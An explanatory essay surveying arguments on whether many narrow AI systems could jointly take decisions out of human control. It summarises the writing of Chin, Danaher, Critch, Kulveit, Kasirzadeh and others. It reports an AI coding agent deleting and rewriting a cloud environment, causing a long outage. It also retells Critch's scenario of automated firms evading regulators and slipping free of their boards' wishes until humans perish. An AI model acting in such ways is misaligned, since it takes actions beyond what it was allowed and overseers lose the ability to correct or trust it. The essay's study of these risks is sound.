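# Can many narrow AI systems together take decisions out of human control?

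## What narrow systems decide, and what it means to be in control

A narrow AI system is built or deployed to do one kind of task, such as ranking posts, scoring loan applications or setting prices. Banks, landlords, employers, social media companies and public agencies use these systems, mostly independently of one another. The question is whether the systems can together put decisions beyond human control, so that people can no longer change what happens in credit, housing, work or public debate, even though no single machine runs all of it. Some writers think they can. Others answer that people and institutions still make the decisions, or that only a much more general kind of AI could take control away from them. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "control", which different writers use to mean quite different things. The factual arguments are hard to follow until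 that word has a fixed meaning.

### Five systems in one week

Imagine a woman who rents a flat, works part-time in a warehouse and receives childcare support from the state. On Monday morning she reads the news on her phone, in an order that a recommendation system chose for her. On Tuesday she asks her bank for a car loan; a credit model scores her payment history, and that score sets the interest rate. She applies for a better job on Wednesday, and the employer's screening software ranks her CV just below the point where the recruiter stops reading. On Thursday her landlord renews the lease at the rent his pricing software recommends. On Friday the benefits agency's risk model flags her claim because her working hours changed twice this year, and the agency holds back her payment until a caseworker reviews the file.

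Five organisations run these five systems, and none of them planned what happened that week. Someone at each organisation could have acted differently. The recruiter could have read further down the list, for example, and the landlord could have typed in a lower rent. But the results all affect one household, and one can lead to another. Without the benefit payment she may miss a loan instalment, which lowers her score, which may matter to the next landlord. She can dispute each decision separately, provided she learns that a system had a part in it. Whether anybody has lost control depends on what "control" means, and on whether the question is about her, the agency or the society they both belong to.

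### Narrow roles, general machines

A general AI system would be a single system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people do. A general-purpose model, typically a large language model, falls somewhere between that and the old single-purpose scorer. A company can use it for many jobs by giving it instructions and data instead of building a new model for each. Being useful for many jobs does not make it a general AI system, because it may handle customers' letters and computer code well but still fall short on much else that people do.

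Some narrow jobs already run on such models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Klarna, a financial technology company that reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant, which came from OpenAI, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The job was narrow, but OpenAI's models also write software and essays. The paper also cites an estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted by late 2025 for 88% of the language-model use that businesses buy through programming interfaces. That figure measures how concentrated the supply is, but it does not show how many loan or benefits decisions run on language models.

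Still, by 2026 "narrow" often describes the role an organisation gives a machine more than the machine itself. If one model fills many roles, systems that look separate may make the same mistakes at the same time, a condition called algorithmic monoculture. A role also stays narrow only as long as the organisation chooses to keep it narrow.

Chin and colleagues use the OECD's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes both the older kind of risk model, which works from explicit rules, and the newer kind, which learns patterns from past cases.

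### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. Their definition starts from whoever has the goal, whereas most definitions used by soldiers, managers and engineers concern command over subordinates or a machine.

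Each condition rules something out. Nobody controls travel faster than light, because it is physically impossible. A lottery player who doesn't cheat has no control over winning, because they can't win reliably. Humanity reliably gets the sunrise it wants but doesn't control it, because the sun would rise anyway.

The definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. An entity can be a person, a company, a government or something as loose as a research community. A system can be any mixture of staff, rules, buildings and software, and it may include the entity itself, as a teacher is part of her own way of teaching. Chin and colleagues define a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that is "yes" when the goal *g* is plausibly attainable and the system *s* can reliably bring it about. An entity is in control of a particular goal *g* if *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" for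 at least one system *s* available to it. It is in control without qualification if every pair of goal and system it actually chooses gives "yes". An entity can therefore control a goal without controlling the smaller goals beneath it. For example, a ministry may meet its budget for childcare support every year and still get many individual claims wrong.

### What a benefits agency needs

Suppose an agency wants to pay eligible families the right amount on time and keep fraud low. It has bought a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check. Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control, and the agency could fail to meet any one of them.

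Being in control requires the ability both to set goals and to change them. Goals come in levels. At the top is an ideal, for example that young children should not grow up poor; below it are the amounts and deadlines; at the bottom are the claims that someone has to check today. Suppose parliament decides that stopping a rightful payment is worse than missing a small fraud. Staff can change their habits within weeks, but the risk model will go on ranking claims by the old standard until somebody retrains or replaces it, and an agency that paid a great deal for the model may put that off. Chin and colleagues describe this as the calcification of initial goals. Lock-in is the usual term for when leaving a system has become too costly or too difficult to be practical.

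The agency also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It reads income records and claim forms, decides which claims look wrong, pays or withholds, and then checks again because its own action has changed the situation. Each part of the loop can break. Sensing fails if the agency counts the frauds it catches but not the families it wrongly cuts off. Chin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bus company measures demand through its timetable app, undercounts elderly passengers and then cuts the routes they use. Deciding can fail through feedback. If investigators open only the files that the model flags, they find fraud only there, and a model that learns from their findings will flag the same kinds of files next year. Deciding can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so that a caseworker almost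 never makes an override, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation. Intervening can fail because a correct decision comes too late, as when the agency restores a payment after the family has lost its flat.

The third requirement, requisite variety, comes from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances its environment produces. A heating system that can cope only with mild weather does not control a room's temperature in a blizzard, and neither does one that measures the temperature once a year. For the agency, the disturbances are unusual families, changes in the law and the number of cases. If its caseworkers can examine 300 files a week and the model flags 3,000, the agency cannot correct the model's errors, however competent each caseworker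 is. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will actually do (its effective variety). The effective variety has to match the disturbances. If the law allows a hardship exemption but the drop-down menu does not include it, the exemption adds nothing to the agency's effective variety.

The last requirement is alignment, which means that the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole, or at least not damage them. Chin and colleagues give an example of misalignment from the Netherlands, which used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag "high-risk" benefits applicants. The flagging discriminated against certain groups, and thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud. Chin and colleagues argue that the system in effect pursued something other than its intended goal, "presumably" picking out features related to nationality and income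 patterns, so their diagnosis is partly conjecture. Tighter alignment also has a drawback, because rules that hold every caseworker strictly to policy take away the discretion that might have rescued an odd but honest claim.

The same Dutch events would fit under sensing, if officials did not see how many accusations were false, or under capacity, if nobody had time to check them. Chin and colleagues accept this overlap and treat the requirements as complementary perspectives. The framework is therefore useful as a checklist but poor for measuring control. It also lets whoever sets the goal define "plausible" and "reliable", so two observers can agree on every fact about an agency and still disagree about whether it is in control.

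### Whose control, and at what level

On this account, a particular person or organisation has or lacks control with respect to particular goals. A lorry driver who steals his cargo is in control of his own plans, but the delivery company has lost control of its deliveries. In the benefits example, a local office with more flagged claims than it can handle has lost control of its caseload, even if the ministry above it can cancel the contract for the model tomorrow. A family that waits a year for the agency to correct a mistake has also lost control of its budget for that year, despite the ministry's powers.

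A loss of control at a low level may stay there or spread to higher levels. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat with four watertight compartments ruptured but sank with five. Much of the dispute is about whether many small losses of control to narrow systems would stay contained, like four ruptured compartments, or together cause a larger failure, as five did. Examples of individual harm, however bad, therefore do not settle it.

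People can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Two booksellers on Amazon each used an automatic repricing system, and together the systems drove the price of one book above $23 million. The sellers could no longer sell the book, but neither system had gained any power over them. Courts face a slower version of this problem. Generative models make false evidence easy to produce, while checking evidence still takes a lot of work, so a court can lose part of its ability to decide on true facts even though every judge is still human. Control can pass from one party to another, for instance from citizens to a government that uses AI to watch them, but it can also disappear, so showing that no AI system has taken control is not enough to show that people still have it.

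### Influence, delegation and loss

In its broadest sense, the framework's "loss of control" includes everyday events, and Chin and colleagues count missed trains and lost elections as examples. By that definition, the answer to the question about narrow systems would be trivially yes, so we need finer distinctions.

*Influence* is any effect of a system on what people believe, choose or receive, whether or not they could undo it. All five systems in the woman's week influence her. *Delegation* means handing a decision to a system while keeping the practical ability to take it back. The landlord delegates if he accepts the recommended rent every month but could easily set another figure tomorrow. *Loss of control* here means that people want to change an outcome but can no longer do so without more hardship or delay than they can bear.

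The conditions about cost and time matter in that last definition. If an appeal takes fourteen months to succeed, someone whose rent is due in two weeks cannot change the outcome in time. The definition also separates practical ability from *formal authority*, the recognised right to make or reverse a decision, whether or not anyone uses it. The caseworker has formal authority to release the payment, but if she has four minutes per file and cannot see why the model flagged this one, she may have no practical ability to use it. A caseworker who follows the model's advice all year may also do so because she agrees with it, so an unused right does not by itself prove that she lacks practical ability. Telling these situations apart takes evidence about what happens when somebody tries to change the outcome.

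### The machine and the outcome

Much of the writing on AI risk uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of the AI itself, rather than of decisions. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the danger in the 2026 International AI Safety Report as a situation in which "at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control". IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of an expert report on general-purpose AI, lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, but puts risks to human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market.

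If loss of control means a machine that nobody can restrain, narrow systems hardly qualify. A credit model does not hide from its owner or resist being switched off. This definition nearly settles the question before anyone looks at the evidence. Chin and colleagues start instead from what people want to keep doing, such as feeding themselves or choosing a government, which leaves open whether narrow systems could cause a loss of control.

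Either kind of control can be lost without the other. A credit model can do exactly what the bank intends and leave a rejected applicant with no way to improve her position. Conversely, Chin and colleagues report that in December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an environment at Amazon's cloud business, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. Amazon had lost control of the agent's actions, but the outage was temporary, not an outcome that people could no longer change.

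One objection applies to both meanings. Some sceptics hold that people never controlled things like markets or public opinion and so cannot lose control of them; others think that outsiders can disturb a complex social system but never steer it. Chin and colleagues reply that steering by incentives and constraints is a real if imperfect form of control, as when a shepherd moves a flock without directing each sheep, and that without such a concept we cannot describe the difference between a government that can affect its economy and one that cannot. This reply seems right, but anyone who claims that narrow systems have taken control from people still has to say what those people could change before the systems arrived.

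### Three ways to lose power

Chin and colleagues write in terms of goals, while Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, writes in terms of power. Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's capacity to find food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life; and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Power over someone is not always domination. For example, a basketball coach may direct a team with its consent and for its good.

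Bales is mainly concerned with AI systems that actively seize power. He thinks incapacitation and disenfranchisement are more plausible if those systems have broadly scoped goals, which extend over long periods and large scales. An example is making as much money as possible, forever, whereas advising on one share trade within the next minute is a narrowly scoped goal. The scope of a system's goals is separate from whether the system is narrow or general, since a very capable general system could have a modest goal. In two footnotes, Bales allows that many systems with narrowly scoped goals might cumulatively incapacitate or disenfranchise people without aiming to. He sets this possibility aside because modelling how so many systems interact "would require its own paper".

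## The case that many narrow systems can jointly take control from people

Bales left open whether many AI systems with modest goals could disempower people without aiming to. Several writers have tried to explain how that might happen. They disagree about what people would lose and when, but their explanations draw on the same six claims:

1. Each organisation that adopts a system has a sensible reason for doing so.
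2. The people whose job is to check the system check it less the longer they use it.
3. Organisations that do without such systems lose ground to those that use them.
4. The systems' effects combine, so that together they change more than any one of them does.
5. Nobody is responsible for the combined effect.
6. By the time people want to go back, going back costs too much or takes too long.

If all six are true of some area of life, people there can no longer change outcomes they want changed, although no single machine or person took that ability away.

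The benefits agency shows how the claims might fit together. It buys a risk model because its caseworkers cannot read every claim. The model is right most weeks, so the caseworkers start to skim the files. The agency has no market rivals, but the ministry compares costs, and an office that still selects files by hand looks expensive. When the agency wrongly stops a payment, it also damages the family's credit score and makes their next lease harder to get. The agency is accountable for the payment and the bank for the score, but nobody is accountable for the combined harm to the family. Ten years later the agency wants to go back to selecting files by hand, but the staff who knew how have retired.

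### Facts and definitions in the argument

Most of the six claims are about facts that researchers can check. They can count how often caseworkers override a model, compare firms that use a system with firms that don't, and time how long an agency takes to replace a system. They can also trace how effects combine when one system's output feeds into another or when many organizations use the same or similar algorithms (algorithmic monoculture).

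The claim about responsibility depends partly on what responsibility means. Perhaps nobody caused the combined effect alone, but a regulator could still have a legal duty to deal with it, or a parliament could have the power to create such a duty. "Too much" and "too long" also need a standard, since a ministry can wait longer than a tenant. The conclusion also follows only if loss of control means losing control of outcomes rather than of the machine itself.

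The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. If the effects don't combine, there are only separate problems, and each organisation could fix its own. If going back stays easy, people have only delegated their decisions. But the argument might hold even if human checks stayed strong, because a caseworker who reads every file carefully still cannot see what the bank and the landlord will do next.

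### Decisions that people cannot follow

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) describes a system of governance that Danaher thought already existed. In an algocracy, computer algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit what the people in the system can do. Prices have this role in a market, and laws and regulations have it in a bureaucracy. Danaher uses the term neutrally and sets aside the idea of computers seizing power for their own ends. A tax office whose software picks people to audit could be an algocracy whether officials request each selection, supervise a process that runs by itself, or play no part.

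Danaher is concerned with legitimacy, the property that gives a public authority the right to coerce people. He argues from a moral premise, that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and a factual one, that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He models the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's objection to epistocracy, which is rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that a procedure must be justifiable to people in terms they can understand, and even if a wise minority made better decisions, everyone else might be unable to examine its reasons. Danaher thinks algorithms may fail Estlund's test more often than human experts do.

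Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. People have traditionally stored similar goods together, so anybody could work out where to find the books. Some of Amazon's warehouses instead used an algorithm that assigned each item to any free shelf space, which put unrelated products side by side. This reduced waste and moved stock faster. The workers knew the purpose of the system, but they couldn't find their way around the shelves without directions from the software. Danaher fears the same could happen in government, where officials might start with systems that are easy to follow and end up with ones that nobody can follow.

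Danaher thinks that insisting on systems people can understand is possible in principle but exceptionally difficult. Companies protect their software as trade secrets, and governments hide theirs so that people cannot game it. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot say why they produce a particular result. Programmers also build new algorithms on top of old ones, so a result may come from the interaction of many pieces that different teams wrote. This last difficulty matters most for narrow systems, because people could understand each piece and still be unable to follow the whole.

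Human review does not reassure Danaher either. European law at the time gave people a right, with exceptions, to refuse important decisions that rested on automated processing alone. But a reviewer can do little with a model that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and judges have to take the experts' word, which would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts. He also doubts that giving everyone their own software assistant would help. He points to chess teams that paired people with computers, where being a top-ranked human player could be a disadvantage because such players second-guessed the machine too often. If that holds elsewhere, people may reasonably stop checking a system because their checks make its results worse.

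Danaher rejects the objection that the managers who ordered such a system and the programmers who built it keep people behind it. He answers that a system can develop beyond what its makers understand, and that handing political authority to programmers would be no improvement. He doesn't want to remove these systems, however. Algorithms can help understaffed tax offices catch evasion and electricity grids use renewable power better, and they may be less biased than officials if their designers take care. These benefits are good support for the claim that each adoption makes sense.

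The warehouse example also shows how far the argument is from establishing loss of control. Amazon got what it wanted more reliably than before, so by Chin and colleagues' definition, its control over its stock increased. The workers understood less, but management could presumably have gone back to shelving by type. Similarly, a parliament may be able to abolish an opaque tax model next month, however illegitimate its use is today. Even the claim that opacity makes a system's use illegitimate is controversial. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of rights and duties, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense.

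### Competition with no one in charge

Danaher says little about competition, which is central to Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to run its course whichever people or machines carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route. Sometimes the easiest way to keep one person from going to the restaurant is to change the whole group's mind. Critch thinks some risks from AI are similar, in that correcting or shutting down one company's system would not be enough to prevent them.

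His main example is a story about what he calls the Production Web. Technology companies develop software assistants that analyse a firm's cash flow, work processes and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them and automate most of their own work. Firms that don't automate begin to lose out. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities make deals faster than anyone else. Together with robotic manufacturers, they eventually trade so much with one another that they need nothing from outside the group. One of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, on generous terms.

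At first people do well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But the companies switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Low prices also make competition cases hard to win, since courts consider whether consumers are worse off. Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' goals will harm humanity, but by then the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

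Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries must relax their rules or decline. Each version ends in the same disaster. Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop that keeps favouring faster production, although he warns against thinking of it as an agent. We can explain the disaster by what many separate agents did or by the competition between them. To address both explanations, Critch wants to give every AI system strong preferences against harming humanity and to reduce competition to a tolerable level.

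Critch's story makes it clearer how nobody could be responsible for a large outcome. If any one company withdrew, another would take its place, so no single company's decision would change the outcome. All three versions of the story end the same way, but this does not show that the ending is likely, because Critch wrote them all.

### Would an obedient company still serve its owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose own essay "What failure looks like" describes a slow loss of control, raised an objection in the discussion of Critch's post. Suppose a company's software is aligned with its shareholders, meaning it does what they want. The company would still automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but it would use the proceeds to benefit its shareholders. They need food and air, and if these ran short, the software would work as hard to secure them as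 it did to secure electricity for the factories. An honest automated chief executive would also tell the board where things were heading. Christiano could not see when such a company would turn against its owners' interests, and he suspected that Critch's story involved misaligned software after all.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his account, the board at first meets regularly with the automated chief executive to correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wants the others to stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly, Critch suggests, because of antitrust law.

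Christiano called it a perfect example of misalignment when software keeps a board happy with each decision but drifts away from what the board really wants. He also thought that looking after people takes too few resources to affect who wins. He estimated that if he saved 95% while the average saver saved 99%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage is tiny but worried about small advantages early on. For example, a faction within one of two rival powers might put efficiency above human values and make that power more productive, in steps too small to alarm any regulator. The other power would then feel forced to follow. Another participant thought that the leading governments would step in, because they could stop such a race and honest AI advisers would warn them that it was going to kill them.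 Critch still put the chance of such a race ending in extinction this century at 10% or more, which is a personal estimate and not the result of a model.

Much of this disagreement is about how much a company loses by having people check its software, which nobody in the exchange measured. Competition will not end a board's meetings to review its software if the company loses very little by holding them, but the meetings will probably stop if they drive away half its customers.

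Christiano's objection also has a gap when we apply it to narrow systems, because aligned software protects only the people it works for. A credit model may serve a bank's shareholders perfectly, but the woman it turns down for a car loan is not one of them. People like her need some other means of influence, such as laws, votes or a different bank.

### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two ways in which AI might cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. According to the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions of quite different kinds gradually weaken society's resilience, until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include disinformation, surveillance and lost jobs,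 which researchers usually discuss as social or ethical problems. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

This argument draws on systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected system affect one another. A local fault can spread, as when a small trading error sets off a chain of automated trades. The fault may grow as it spreads, either because one system builds on another's faulty output or because its effects return to where it began and set it off again. Past a threshold, even a modest disturbance can change how the entire system behaves.

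She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, personalised propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to help develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, and automated trading makes markets less stable.

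Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts cause financial markets to collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to restore order together. Faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications, previously a nuisance, become serious. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

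Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but trade and travel recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. The figures in the scenario are also invented, and Kasirzadeh says that researchers still have to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and test them against historical data.

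This version depends heavily on effects combining and much less on competition. In it, people lose control without any machine gaining it. However, the trigger is an orchestrated attack, so somebody may well be responsible for at least the final step.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because these institutions need people. People influence them explicitly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly because nothing gets done without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit influence matters more, and that we tend to overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

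In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Businesses sell people coffee because they can pay for it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments have needed their citizens' taxes, military service and willingness to obey the law. That gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and it meant soldiers and police officers could refuse an order. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue, keep order and spread the ideas, these restraints weaken even if nobody sets out to abolish them.

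The paper's best historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens, so they can be less responsive to them. The comparison only partly supports the theory. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so what a state was like before the money arrived seems to matter too.

The three institutions might keep one another in check, for instance through state regulation of the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can just as easily work against people. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could do the same. Friendlier laws and a more accepting public would then increase their profits, which would pay for more lobbying and persuasion.

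Attempts to repair one institution can also weaken another. Suppose that AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone by taxing the profits. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state protected them from manipulative AI content, it would gain more power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more power over the state would help with that problem, but whatever shaped their opinions would then have more effect on policy.

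Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live very well while their share of influence shrinks. They might receive income from investments or the state while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what to produce. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what existing laws mean. Human culture might flourish and still become marginal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which produce remarkable art but have relatively little influence within the states where they exist.

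In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even in a rich economy. A state that no longer needed its citizens might treat them as a threat to manage. Culture might change too fast for people to understand, or become too manipulative for them to resist.

Relative disempowerment is a loss of control only if people can no longer redirect the economy when they want to, regardless of how comfortably they live. Figures such as labour's share of GDP do not measure whether people still have this ability.

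### The cost of going back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mostly about rivalry between states, but its short passage on the erosion of control gives the most direct account of why people might be unable to change course. In that account, AI begins by writing emails and handling administrative work, then goes on to run projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for a person to manage. Firms that refuse to rely on it fall behind. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need still more of it to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies have the same problem, since one without automated defences would be no match for one that had them. The paper describes people losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, rather than through a coup.

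Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without doing immense harm. But people do control power grids in important ways, by deciding which power stations to build, setting prices and replacing equipment a piece at a time. People can depend on something and still control it, provided that they can change the parts while the rest keeps running. The danger arises if, as Hendrycks and colleagues also claim, people lose the necessary skills and no one can disentangle the economy from its AI systems. They offer no data for these claims, so the passage explains how going back might become impractical but is not evidence that it will.

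### How capable the machines would have to be

The versions of this argument differ on what people would lose, when they would lose it, and what the AI would have to be able to do.

| Version | When | What people lose | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danaher | Already under way in 2016, and growing | The legitimacy of public decisions | Find patterns in data that officials then rely on |
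| Critch | A possible future | Control of production, and eventually their lives | Run companies and do engineering without staff |
| Kasirzadeh | A build-up of harms, with a scenario set in 2040 | The ability to recover from a shock | Many different things in different systems, with no superintelligence |
| Kulveit and colleagues | A forecast, with some early signs | Influence over economy, culture and state, permanently | Replace people in almost all the roles that institutions need them for |
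| Hendrycks and colleagues | A forecast that begins with routine office work | The practical ability to do without AI | Manage businesses and defences beyond human capacity |

Only Danaher's version clearly applies to the narrow systems that organisations already had when he wrote, and its conclusion is the mildest. Kasirzadeh says that no single AI application in her account is an immediate existential threat, but her scenario includes autonomous agents and AI-designed pathogens, which are very different from credit-scoring systems. Kulveit and colleagues contrast AI with earlier inventions that automated narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic. A calculator does sums, but people still decide which sums are worth doing, and past automation let workers move on to more complex jobs. On this view, people kept their influence through earlier waves of narrow automation and start to lose it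 when machines can compete with them at nearly all mental work. Kulveit and colleagues do mention that automated systems for product recommendation, trading and logistics already make some economic choices, but they regard these as a small part of all economic decision-making.

This does not quite rule out the more serious conclusions for narrow systems. Institutions would stop needing people only if machines filled almost all the roles that people fill now, but a thousand systems with one task each might do that together. Somebody would still have to connect those tasks by deciding what to do with an unusual case, noticing when two systems contradict each other, and changing the systems' goals when the law changes. People do this work at the benefits agency, and as long as they do, the agency needs them and they have some power to change what it does. In Critch's story, people lose that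 power when the management software stops advising managers and starts directing their staff.

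## The case that people and institutions still decide

In Critch's story, the automated company's board orders an end to review meetings. People bought the software, chose its goals and could have kept the meetings. Facts like these make many readers doubt that machines are taking control. Some say the systems' owners hold the power. Others say that ordinary people never had the control they are supposed to be losing, that organisations adopt AI too slowly for the danger to arrive unnoticed, or that societies will fight back. Some of these objections conflict, since someone who thinks the public never had much control has little reason to expect it to win a fight over AI.

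### Somebody owns the machine

On this view, talk of AI taking control misdescribes the power that some people have over others. A bank commissions its credit model, decides which losses the model should avoid and keeps the profit. When the model turns down a car loan applicant, the bank has made a choice about its own money. Similarly, a landlord who accepts the rent that software suggests is the one who collects it. Talk of AI taking control also suits the people who have that power, because nobody can sue an algorithm or vote it out.

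Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) provide the theory behind this objection in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think it is a mistake to see large AI models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing and print, which pass on what other people know, and to markets and bureaucracies, which condense what people know so that strangers can coordinate. Somebody buying bread doesn't need to know about the wheat harvest, because the price reflects it. But the price is "lossy", meaning that it leaves out most of the detail, so nobody can work out the state of the harvest from the price alone. Official statistics similarly condense information about a population, and a language model condenses an enormous body of text.

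People often talk about markets and states as if they had intentions, and Farrell and colleagues think we do the same with chatbots. They would rather ask who gains from the models, who loses, and which groups can organise to defend their interests. They particularly worry that, because a few companies own the large models, those companies may be able to keep the benefits of efficiency at everyone else's expense.

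Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, extended the argument in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, which also covers recommendation systems. They call any simplified representation of something complex a coarse-graining. In one of their examples, merchants in nineteenth-century Chicago needed a few standard grades of grain so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners, who bought from farmers, mixed good grain with worse until the mixture only just qualified for a better grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

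The elevator owners clearly had power over the farmers, which fits the objection. But knowing who owned the elevators did not help the farmers much. A rejected borrower is in a similar position if she knows which bank turned her down but not what in her record counted against her.

The comparison with markets is also a problem for the objection, because nobody owns a price in the way that somebody heads a bureaucracy. Farrell and colleagues mention the financial crisis of 2008. Before it, central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables, and the financial system looked stable while trouble built up in the housing market, to which central banks paid little attention. Nobody was using the crisis as a tool. If narrow systems together behave like a market, their combined result may have no owner even if each system has one.

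Even the owners may get less control than they expect. Farrell and Shalizi describe how senior officials in China have judged provincial administrators by figures such as GDP growth, which the administrators have learned to manipulate. In Maoist China, exaggerated harvest figures led the central authorities to take crops that people needed, and over 30 million starved. Language models might give the centre better reports, but junior officials could influence those reports by changing the documents that the models summarise. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies with language models will be less controllable than either critics or enthusiasts imagine. If they are right, citizens could lose control without any official gaining it.

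The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies differently in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He reads the economist Tyler Cowen's response to Kulveit and colleagues as assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. Like Critch, Mowshowitz thinks competition will separate ownership from control, because owners who insist on approving each step will lose to those who don't. Mowshowitz is imagining AI that outperforms people in essentially every field. His answer is a serious one if the systems can run businesses, but it doesn't apply to a credit model that only produces scores.

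Farrell and colleagues also claim that making today's kind of model larger will not turn it into an intelligent agent. This claim is now harder to rely on. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, are usually sceptical of AI companies' claims, but in May 2026 they and three colleagues accepted that there was growing evidence that AI agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. The ownership objection can still hold, since such an agent belongs to somebody, but human control depends on whether the owner can still follow and correct what the agent does.

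Under this objection, people have somewhere to send their complaints, which is important for anyone writing a law. But the objection leaves open whether complaining can change anything, and who could undo a harm that several owners cause together.

### How much control was there to lose?

If most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to shut down a data centre, they probably couldn't make it happen, and certainly not quickly, because the company has legal rights and the courts would hear its case. Even a very large majority might need years. Companies broke laws and rich people bought influence long before anybody worried about AI, and for most of history ordinary people had almost no say over their governments. It is therefore unclear what control narrow systems have taken away.

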